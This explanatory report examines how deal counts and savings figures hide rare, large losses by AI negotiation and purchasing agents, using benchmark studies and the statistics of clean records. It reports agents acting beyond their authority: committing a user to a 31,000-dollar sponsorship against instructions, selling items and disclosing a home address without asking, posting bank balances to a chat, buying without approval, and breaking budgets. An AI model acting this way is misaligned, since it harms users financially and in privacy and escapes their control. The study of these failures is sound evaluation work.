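The average profit margin on closed deals did not reveal this, because it was about 26% for all the weakest agents. A better measure was the share of available profit that each agent failed to earn, which includes both losses and missed good deals. This share was 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

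Zhang and colleagues then had seven models run a business through a chain of such deals. Each business had running costs and went bankrupt if its cash ran out. GLM-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 survived every session. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini in half.

In the main test, Grok 4.20 had won almost the same share of the bargaining room as GPT-5.5, so that average did not indicate a risk of bankruptcy. There is too little evidence to conclude that Grok 4.20 is the riskier of the two, because a model with a one in four chance of bankruptcy in each session would still survive four sessions about 32% of the time.

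These bankruptcies also differ from a tail loss. The researchers attribute them to small mistakes in conceding or walking away, which added up over a session.

### Contracts that lose money for one side

When price is the only term, a model can spot a bad deal by comparing two numbers, but other contracts take some calculation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested models on contracts that set both the quantity of goods and the total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were used in 9,840 negotiations, with a model on each side. The prompts included the profit formulas and the odds of each level of demand, but no advice about which contract to offer.

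The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, but those in the weakest of three tiers accepted a contract that lost money for one of the two sides in 19.2% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagship models. Liang and Xu conclude that companies using weaker models need software that checks the profit on every contract.

The test deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-off that usually surround such systems, to show how the models behave without them. The 19.2% is therefore not the failure rate of any purchasing system in use. It is more relevant to a consumer who connects a cheap model to an email account and lets it agree to things.

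A deal rate counts all of these contracts as successes. A common measure of how well a negotiation went, the sum of the two sides' profits, can do the same. A contract that earns the buyer $120 and costs the seller $20 creates the same $100 as one that earns each side $50. The models in the experiment achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible combined profit, before any cost of delay.

A short trial would expose the weakest models but not the mid-tier ones. If 19.2% of negotiations end in a losing contract, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent negotiations is less than 1 in 40,000. If the rate is 0.6%, the chance is about 74%. The chance that a user sees no loss of their own is higher still, because the other party sometimes bears the loss.

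Liang and Xu counted every contract with a negative profit, however small the loss, so these are not rates of tail losses. Their results, like those from TERMS-Bench, suggest that better averages do not come with more hidden harm. The flagship models created 98.9% of the possible value, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier, and accepted fewer losing contracts.

### Broken budgets and overpayment in older models

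An earlier experiment had less clear-cut results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models haggled with one another over real cars, electronics and houses. The buyer knew the retail price and had a budget, while the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed buyers to reject any deal above the budget and sellers to reject any price below cost.

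Budgets in the test ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the test shows whether the models would refuse to make one.

| Model | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
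| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Among the buyer agents, o3 got the largest average discount from the retail price, but it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Someone who ranked the agents by average discount would have picked o3 without knowing that it overspent more often.

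That comparison is the closest these tests come to showing a high average alongside more broken limits, but the pattern doesn't hold for all nine models. GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator overall and among the worst at keeping to a budget. The experiment also gives no evidence that o3's discounts came from the same behavior as its broken budgets.

The violations depended heavily on the user's budget. No buyer overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price. An agent could therefore build up a spotless record with well-off users and then overspend for a user who can least afford it.

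When users had generous budgets, some models paid more than the retail price, typically after telling the seller their budget when asked. They had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake. A score that records only whether the agent closed a deal within budget would count these overpriced purchases as successes.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a buyer's results depended more on the seller than on the buyer's own model. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. An agent's average saving therefore depends partly on which sellers it has dealt with. In the supply-chain experiment, changing which company's flagship model acted as the seller also shifted the profit split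 by 7 to 18 points.

Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had late-2025 models negotiate with copies of themselves and compared the opening offer with the final price. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so sellers who opened higher usually got a higher final price.

Measuring savings from the seller's opening price can make a bad purchase look like a good one. Suppose a seller opens at $100 and an agent gets the price down to $80. If the seller had opened at $140 and the agent had paid $110, the user would be $30 worse off, but a vendor using this measure would report $30 saved instead of $20.

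Later models seem to keep to a plain spending limit better, since only one of the 13 in TERMS-Bench ever agreed to an impossible deal. But the two tests also had different kinds of sellers. In the older experiment, the seller was a language model that sometimes agreed to sell below cost, which made it much easier for a buyer to end up in a deal that neither side should have accepted.

### How the Princeton researchers score violations

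Negotiation tests mostly record prices. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider range of failures. It tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assignments for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

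The researchers ran each task five times and calculated 12 measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same results when it repeats a task. Robustness covers whether it copes with technical faults and rephrased instructions. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety covers how often and how badly it breaks rules.

The researchers had a language model check each τ-bench conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. Each violation had a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If a task contained several violations, the worst one counted. The safety score is

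1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

An otherwise faultless agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99) or a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability figure, which is the average of the other three groups. They argue that safety violations are a tail phenomenon and that averaging would hide them. For example, if safety made up a quarter of the overall figure, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would lose only a quarter of a percentage point, and a slight improvement in consistency would make up for it. The researchers instead treat any decline in safety separately, so good results elsewhere can't offset it.

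Their safety score has a similar weakness, because the severity scale stops at 1. Suppose one agent commits a high-severity violation in 1 task in 1,000, like agent B, and another makes a low-severity mistake in 1 task in 100. They score 0.999 and 0.9975, so the first agent looks safer. But if each violation costs $30,000 and each mistake costs $60, the first agent loses an average of $30 per task and the second loses $0.60. Anyone who uses the score for decisions about money should also look at the number of high-severity violations, which the researchers report too.

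Measuring consistency wouldn't reveal rare large losses either. For each task, the researchers calculate consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs of five scores only 0.36. An agent that succeeds in 999 runs of 1,000 scores 0.996, however large the loss in the failed run.

The newest models committed far fewer violations than the older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. But overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models became much more accurate. Many models that could solve a task solved it only some of the time, or failed when the researchers reworded the request.

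These results suggest that ordinary safety has improved, but they can't rule out rare large losses. Each model had 130 conversations, from five runs of 26 tasks. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large loss in each conversation would have about an 88% chance of completing 130 independent conversations without one.

### An office market, a conference, a keyboard and a bank balance

Four cases with real users show what deal counts and savings totals can miss. The best documented is a week-long experimental market that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran in December 2025. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking with their users. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

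Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in one version, the only one that led to real exchanges. In two others, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

The participants didn't notice the difference between Haiku's deals and Opus's. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

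These agents were new to their users, who had no earlier record to consult. A count of deals would have shown part of Haiku's disadvantage, because Haiku closed about two fewer deals per person. In the real market, one agent bought an employee a snowboard of the same model the employee already owned, and the count would have included that purchase as a success. The $100 budget kept all of these mistakes small.

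The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco company, asked an agent on a platform called Tasklet to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. By morning, the agent had gone against his instructions and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's request contains conflicting instructions.

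This case is the model for agent B's $30,000 loss, but Heyneman paid much less than the $31,000 his agent had exposed him to. After he told the organizers that he couldn't afford the fee, they threatened to bar him, and he paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

Heyneman already used several AI bots to organize his life, though neither article gives the number of jobs this one had done. A total of the money saved would have left out this episode because the job was not meant to save money. A score that included costs would have shown a loss of $31,000 if it was recorded when the agent agreed to the deal, or about $4,600 if it was recorded when Heyneman paid.

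Matt Robb, the Toronto reviewer whose Muse agent sold a keyboard without asking him, had an even shorter record by which to judge the agent. Within a day of Robb putting it in charge, a stranger came to his house late at night to collect the keyboard. The agent had given the buyer Robb's home address. The Los Angeles Times reported that when the buyer arrived, the agent messaged him from Robb's account to say Robb was there. For another item, the agent suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

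A count of completed sales would have included the keyboard as a success. Any measure in dollars would have missed the disclosure of the address, because it cost Robb no money that evening. The offer below the minimum would have affected the average sale price only if someone had accepted it, and that sale would also have raised the count of deals.

Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, had used SpaceXAI's Grok Bot since August without any trouble, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. One agent could read his bank accounts, and a separate one worked in his company's Slack chat. Then an employee alerted him to a message there that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on his house and his regular bills.

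Mac said that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. He had given it read-only bank access, so it could not move money, but it could still pass on what it read. His case is the clearest example of an agent failing without warning after a clean record. The message would not have changed a score based on savings or deals, because the agent had neither spent money nor lost a deal.

The same article describes a smaller failure. Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, said that her Instinct agent functions perfectly 90% of the time. It normally asks her to approve purchases through a link, but the link only appeared for credit card payments. When she had store credit from a returned swimsuit, the agent used it to buy a bikini without her approval. Every earlier card purchase could have gone smoothly without showing how the agent would handle store credit.

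### Whether agents take rare risks for a better average

The tests clearly show that deal rates hide bad deals. Models with nearly the same deal rate differ widely in what they win for their users, and some have agreed to deals that lost money or went over budget. These problems were common enough for researchers to find them in a few hundred or a few thousand negotiations.

Outside benchmarks for financial trading agents, no published study appears to have measured an AI agent raising its average result by taking rare, catastrophic risks. The evidence for that danger comes from arithmetic, the experience of hedge funds and experiments on parts of the mechanism. The negotiation results neither confirm nor refute it, because the agents in those studies could not get a better price by accepting a small chance of ruin.

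The closest studies examine severe failures but not whether they bring any benefit. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) uses 120 scripted episodes to test how agents handle stored information. Jiang, Yuan and Li warn that a model with 78% average accuracy may still leak data in 4% of episodes. They also found that shortening a benchmark to save time tends to remove the rare, severe events, even though these events distinguish a model that mostly works from one that occasionally causes harm.

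*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 20 models notice a risk and change course. When there was a safe way to finish the task, the leading models rarely refused, and when there was none, they most often proposed an alternative. This suggests that an agent may avoid a danger it can recognize. However, it may see no sign of danger in a contract clause that causes trouble once in 10,000 jobs.

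*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) comes closer to measuring rare large losses, because it compares the most dangerous steps in an agent's work instead of the average step. On all four models tested, severe risks were less common with the paper's method for restraining agents than with existing methods. However, the comparison uses a program's estimate of each step's risk, not the money users gained or lost.

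The four cases don't fill the gap because, as far as the accounts show, none of the agents was gambling for a better result. They misread instructions, used a permission more freely than the user expected or mixed up two chat groups. Such errors can cause rare, serious harm after a clean record, but they bring no extra savings in the meantime. Comparing agents by savings would therefore not favor agents that make such errors.

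The cases also don't show how common such errors are. Most people whose agent makes a mistake never speak to a reporter, so one widely shared story from Muse's millions of users could mean an error for one user in a thousand or one in several million. Mac's agent had worked for weeks without trouble, but nobody has published how many jobs it did before the mistake.

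## How many jobs a record needs before rare losses show

Shane Mac's agent ran for weeks without trouble before it posted his bank balances. How strongly those weeks suggested the agent was safe depends on how many jobs it did and how rare a mistake Mac wanted to rule out. The arithmetic is simplest if every job has the same loss probability p, independent of the others. In practice, jobs can go wrong together, vendors change their agents, and losses vary in size, so a real record is usually weaker evidence than the same number of independent, identical jobs.

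### When the first loss will probably appear

An agent gets through one job without a tail loss with probability 1 − p, and through n jobs with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one tail loss in n jobs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To find how many jobs give a chance c of seeing a loss, set this expression equal to c and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to enroll. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* assumed that 6% of patients would have an adverse reaction and chose a level of 95%, which gives 48.4 patients.

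| Loss probability | Jobs for a 50% chance of a loss | Years at 50 jobs a year | Jobs for a 95% chance of a loss | Years at 50 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 1.4 | 299 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 14 | 2,995 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 139 | 29,956 | 599 |

Agent B is in the middle row. Someone who starts using B at age 30 has an even chance of suffering the $30,000 loss by 44, and a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 90 without it. A 1 in 1,000 event has only a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 attempts, though people often expect it to have happened by then.

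### What a clean record proves

The table starts from a known loss probability. A user with a clean record knows n instead and wants to know p. Many values of p could have produced the record, including zero, but a large p would make it a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

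(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean jobs, p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

Many doctors know the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. They looked at published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the size of the series.

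The 3/n approximation is good even for short records. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where 3/n gives 15% and 6%. A clean trial of 50 jobs therefore can't rule out a loss probability of 5%. At that rate, an agent with B's gains and losses would lose its user about $1,440 a job on average.

Some agent researchers use the rule to plan their tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, notes that researchers need a few hundred runs without damage in each setting to claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

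"95% confidence" means that an agent with a loss probability p of 3/n or more has at least a 95% chance of showing a loss within n jobs, not that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n after a clean record. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents on 299 jobs each, and every agent has a loss probability just over 1 in 100. About 50 will finish with a clean record by luck. Applying the rule to those 50 gives a limit of about 1 in 100, which is wrong for all of them. The rule still meets its 95% level because the other 950 or so agents had at least one loss.

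If 100 of the 1,000 agents never caused tail losses, about 145 would finish without a loss, and about 45 of those, almost a third, would be bad. The 5% is the share of bad agents that pass. To find what share of the passing agents are bad, the tester also needs to know how many bad agents entered the test. *The Rule of Three and Confidence Intervals* explains that, because only one loss-free record is possible for a given n, the 95% describes the whole procedure, including what the tester would have concluded after one loss or ten.

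The value 3/n is an upper bound on p at this confidence level, not an estimate of p, and the true figure could be far lower. In drug safety, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make side effects never seen in trials look more common than they are.

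### How long the record must be for the decision

A user doesn't need to know p exactly. It is enough to know whether p is low enough for the agent to be worth having. An agent that gains g in an ordinary job and loses L in a tail loss has a positive expected value if

(1 − p) × g − p × L > 0, so p < g / (g + L)

The rule of three puts p below this break-even value once 3/n is smaller than it, which takes

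n = 3 × (g + L) / g

clean jobs. For B, g is $60 and L is $30,000, so the break-even value is 1 in 501 and the record has to contain about 1,500 clean jobs. At 50 jobs a year, that is 30 years.

Choosing B over A takes longer, because B's advantage in an ordinary job is only $20 and the break-even value falls to about 1 in 1,500. Showing that B is the better agent would take a clean record of about 4,500 jobs (3 × 30,060 / 20). One user would need 90 years to collect that many, while a vendor could do it in days by pooling its users' records, although jobs from many users are less likely to be independent.

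The same calculation works for the exposures that agents take on in ordinary bargains:

| Choice | Gain in an ordinary job | Gap between an ordinary result and a tail loss | Break-even loss probability | Clean jobs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a $900 phone for $870 without buyer protection | $30 | $900 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| Using B instead of no agent | $60 | $30,060 | 1 in 501 | 1,500 |
| Using B instead of A | $20 | $30,060 | 1 in 1,503 | 4,500 |
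| Cutting a driver's liability limit | $200 a year | $400,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 years |

The number of jobs needed depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If B's savings and loss were both ten times as large, the record would still need 1,500 jobs. Multiplying both sides of the formula by g shows why. The total saved over the clean record, n × g, has to equal 3 × (g + L), which is roughly three times the loss. B has to save about $90,000 without a tail loss before its record justifies risking a $30,000 loss. B's extra savings over A have to reach the same $90,000 to justify choosing B.

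Users can therefore quickly check a record by dividing the total saved by three, which gives roughly the largest loss that the record can justify risking. Pine's chief executive cited average savings of $750 per user. Even if a customer saved that amount in equal steps with no losses, the record would justify risking a loss of at most $250. If a user could not easily absorb B's loss and so counts it double, the requirement rises from 1,500 jobs without a loss to about 3,000.

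An agent can fail this test and still be worth using. B saves almost $30 a job on average but has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 jobs without a tail loss. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent needs a probability of a tail loss nearly 60 times lower than the break-even value. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence against an agent, even though passing it is good evidence in the agent's favor.

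### Records with one or two losses

The rule of three no longer applies after a tail loss, but the reasoning behind it does. After one loss in n jobs, the upper limit is the value of p at which a record with no more than one loss would have a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no loss and the second is the chance of exactly one. For long records, the solution is about 4.7/n, or about 6.3/n with two losses.

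| Tail losses in the record | Simple estimate of p | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Jobs to show that B is worth having | Jobs to show that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n | 2,380 | 7,130 |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n | 3,150 | 9,460 |

Suppose an agent like B completes 1,500 clean jobs and then has a tail loss on the next one. The upper limit on p rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 316, so the record no longer shows that the agent is worth having. The loss raises this limit by only a little more than half, whereas the simple estimate goes from zero to 1 in 1,501. *First time seeing a rare event* uses a different method to reach almost the same upper limit, and also gives a lower limit of about 0.1/n. After one loss in 1,501 jobs, p could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 320.

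*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates the reliability of trained control policies, calculates similar figures for a simulated environment. Showing at 90% confidence that a policy fails in no more than 5% of episodes takes 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. Each failure therefore adds about 30 episodes to the test. The number of episodes needed rises steeply if the true failure rate is close to the 5% limit, because new failures occur almost as fast as additional episodes can offset them.

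### What a user can believe after n clean jobs

Most users want a probability statement that the rule of three doesn't give them. Bayesian statistics provides one but requires an extra assumption. The user first states a prior, which describes how probable each value of p seemed before the first job. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the record to give a posterior, which describes how probable each value is now.

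A common choice for someone who claims to know nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean jobs, the posterior density is (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m, the chance that the next m jobs are clean, over this posterior gives

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a run of clean jobs, the chance that the next run of the same length is also clean is only slightly more than one half. After 50 clean jobs, for example, the chance that the next 50 are clean is 51/101, or 50.5%. For a 95% chance of a clean year of 50 jobs, the user would need 949 clean jobs first.

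Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts out knowing similarly little about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Civil aircraft systems must often have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Establishing by testing alone that a system has even odds of running a billion more hours without failure would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

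With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1), almost exactly the limit from the rule of three. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that Bayesian and classical confidence have "radically different meanings." The Bayesian result is a probability about this particular agent, and its reliability depends on the prior.

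The two approaches also lead to different decisions. Expected value depends only on the average of p, which is 1/(n + 2) under this posterior. An agent with B's gains and losses would therefore be worth having on average after about 500 clean jobs, and better than A after about 1,500. A user who wants protection against the worst plausible case would use the rule of three, which requires records three times as long.

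The uniform prior is a strange way to represent ignorance, however. It assigns a 50% probability to the agent ruining its user in more than half of all jobs, which nobody considering the agent would believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice of prior matters. After 20 clean trials, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 13.3% across a family of priors that includes the common ones meant to express no opinion.

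Winkler and colleagues recommend using what people already know about a risk. Their example is a new contrast agent, which doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Suppose a doctor had expected the new risk to be about the same as the old and was 95% sure that it was less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, that doctor should put the average risk at 0.022% and the 95% limit at 0.11%.

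An informative prior can also largely determine the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer thinks that nearly all agents like B have a loss probability of about 1 in 1,000, and believes this as firmly as if it came from 1,000 earlier jobs with one loss. After 50 jobs without a loss, the reviewer's average estimate for B falls to 1 in 1,050, still well above the 1 in 1,503 at which B would match A.

The second reviewer thinks most agents never sign dangerous contracts and a few sign them often. This prior is equivalent to only 100 jobs with a tenth of a loss, and it gives slightly better than even odds that p is below 1 in 100,000. After the same 50 clean jobs, this reviewer's average estimate of p is 1 in 1,500, and one more clean job makes the agent look better than A. The reviewers started with the same average risk and saw the same record, but they disagree about how risk varies between agents,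 and 50 results from one agent can't show who is right.

In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and its buyer wants even odds that it will run for another million without failing. The buyer would have needed to give a million failure-free hours a 45.8% chance before the test began, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points. Past success by the same developer doesn't help much either. If all four of a vendor's earlier agents turned out to be safe, a buyer who started with no opinion should give the next one a 5/6 probability of being safe.

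One response is to avoid choosing a single prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of priors and calculate the worst-case probability that the software will keep working. This protects a reviewer from false precision, but the reviewer still has to supply some knowledge. Suppose a reviewer will commit only to 80% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, all the possible values of p are so close to 1 in 1,000, just above or just below it, that clean jobs can't tell them apart, so no number of clean jobs raises the guaranteed confidence above 80%.

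### When a cautious limit leads to a worse decision

Using the upper limit in place of p is usually safe when deciding whether to trust one agent. It can fail when the decision compares two risks, because it may set a worst case for the new option against an average for the old one. A doctor who compared the old contrast agent's known 0.15% with the new one's limit of 1.8% would stay with the old one, even if the new one was probably safer. Similarly, a user of B might refuse a replacement with the same savings and 1,000 clean jobs, because its limit of 3 in 1,000 is three times B's known risk.

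A cautious estimate of one probability can also make another danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues describe an experimental screening program for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To find the chance that Casey had the disorder, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but nobody had yet seen a false positive.

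The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Treating this pessimistic limit as the true rate lowers the estimated chance that the baby, Casey, has the disorder to less than 2%. With an informative prior based on medical advice, the researchers put the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000 and her chance at 5.3%, almost three times as high.

Someone who approves an agent's contracts can make the same mistake. Suppose that 1 contract in 10,000 contains a ruinous clause, and that a program that always catches such clauses has raised no false alarms in 3,000 safe contracts. It now flags a contract that would save $4,000 if safe and cost $30,000 if not. If the approver takes the rule-of-three limit of 1 in 1,000 as the false-alarm rate, the chance that the contract is ruinous is about 9%, and signing it appears to have an expected gain of about $900.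 If the approver instead uses the average false-alarm rate given by a uniform prior, about 1 in 3,000, the chance is 23% and signing has an expected loss of about $3,900.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should report the whole range of probabilities honestly and allow for caution only when making the decision. An analyst comparing average results would therefore use the posterior average. A user who could not survive a large loss can then openly add a margin for it, for example by counting a $30,000 loss as $60,000.

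### Stopping a trial early

Testers can sometimes end a trial early without harm. If an agent needs a clean record to pass, the trial can end at its first tail loss. A trial of B planned for 4,500 jobs would then end after about 990 on average. A tester can also stop at any point while the record is clean and use the rule of three on the jobs done so far to set an upper limit on the tail-loss rate. The limit is wrong only if the agent stays clean for more than 3/p jobs, and the chance of that is below 5% no matter how often the tester checks the record.

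Restarting the count after a loss invalidates the limit. An agent with a loss probability of 1 in 100 takes about 1,900 jobs on average to complete 299 in a row without a loss. A vendor that shows only its agent's latest run without a loss can therefore make almost any agent pass by waiting long enough.

Extending the trial after a loss is more tempting, and the harm is less obvious. Suppose a tester plans to accept an agent after 1,500 jobs without a loss but, after one loss, continues to 2,380 jobs and accepts the agent if there is no second loss. Each limit is correct for a trial planned at that length from the start. Using both raises the chance that an agent exactly at the break-even value passes from 5% to 7.6%. Adding a third chance, with two losses allowed in 3,150 jobs, raises it to 9.4%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that,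 in tests of AI agents for dangerous abilities, a rule that can also accept an agent after failures needs its own calibration.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the same problem for a team that watches a reliability dashboard and stops when the figures first look good. One remedy is a running score that works like a gambler's money. The score starts at 1, rises slightly after each job without a tail loss, and falls sharply after each job with one. The tester sets the odds so that the game is fair for an agent at the break-even value and a losing one for a worse agent. In a fair game, a gambler has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so an agent at break-even or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20. The same limit applies to how often Foster and Young's mimic survives.

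For the score, let p0 be the break-even loss probability and p1 a lower one that the tester hopes the agent has. One-tenth of p0 is a reasonable choice if the tester expects few losses. An agent with B's gains and losses then needs about 1,670 jobs to pass with no tail loss, 2,950 with one and 4,230 with two. The fixed trials needed 1,500, 2,380 and 3,150. The score requires more jobs because it lets the tester check the results after every job. Setting p1 = 0 removes the need for extra jobs and turns the test into the rule of three, but a single loss then sets the score to zero permanently.

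A poor choice of p1 makes the test slower but not invalid. With B's true loss probability of 1 in 1,000, its score would tend to shrink if p1 were one-tenth of p0. If p1 were half of p0, B would pass after about 9,800 jobs on average, or nearly 200 years of one user's bills.

Other methods are more flexible but need more jobs. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester checks it and doesn't require choosing p0 or p1. With a clean record, it would fall below B's break-even value after about 5,840 jobs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the permitted error among all the times a tester might look. Its limit suits averages much better than rare events, and would take more than 4 million clean jobs to fall below the same value.

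Dividing the error works well for a few planned looks. A tester can allow 2.5% for each of two, and accept an agent like B after about 1,850 clean jobs or after about 2,800 jobs with no more than one loss. For a tester who wants to be able to stop after any job, the procedure with the running score is:

1. Before the first job, write down what counts as a tail loss, the usual gain g and the loss L. Calculate p0 = g / (g + L). To compare the agent with another one, use its extra gain divided by (g + L).
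2. Choose p1, for example p0 / 10, and don't change it later.
3. Start the score at 1. After each job without a tail loss, multiply it by (1 − p1) / (1 − p0), which is about 1.0018 for B compared with no agent. After each tail loss, multiply it by p1 / p0, which is 0.1.
4. Accept the agent if the score reaches 20.
5. Give up at any time, for any reason. If the trial continues after a loss, keep the score as it is and never restart it.

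*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested software that keeps this kind of score. Across six settings, the highest rate of wrong passes was 4.71%. The researchers also had one simulated agent cross the threshold on its 14th task and then fail 340 times in a row. The agent kept its pass, as the mathematics requires, because the 5% covers the chance of ever crossing the threshold. A user who keeps an agent after the trial therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop using it.

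## Why a long record can still mislead

All the job counts so far assume that an agent's next jobs will be like its past ones. That assumption was wrong for the simulated agent that passed its trial and then failed 340 times in a row. Shared causes, losses of different sizes and unreported losses can also make a record weaker evidence than its number of jobs suggests. A simple correction often gives a rough estimate of how much weaker.

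### A new version of the agent

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers in April 2026, according to Quartz (2026). A household that gave it jobs at a rate of 50 a year would have reached about two dozen by October. Even if none of those jobs caused a loss, the household could rule out only loss probabilities above about 12% per job.

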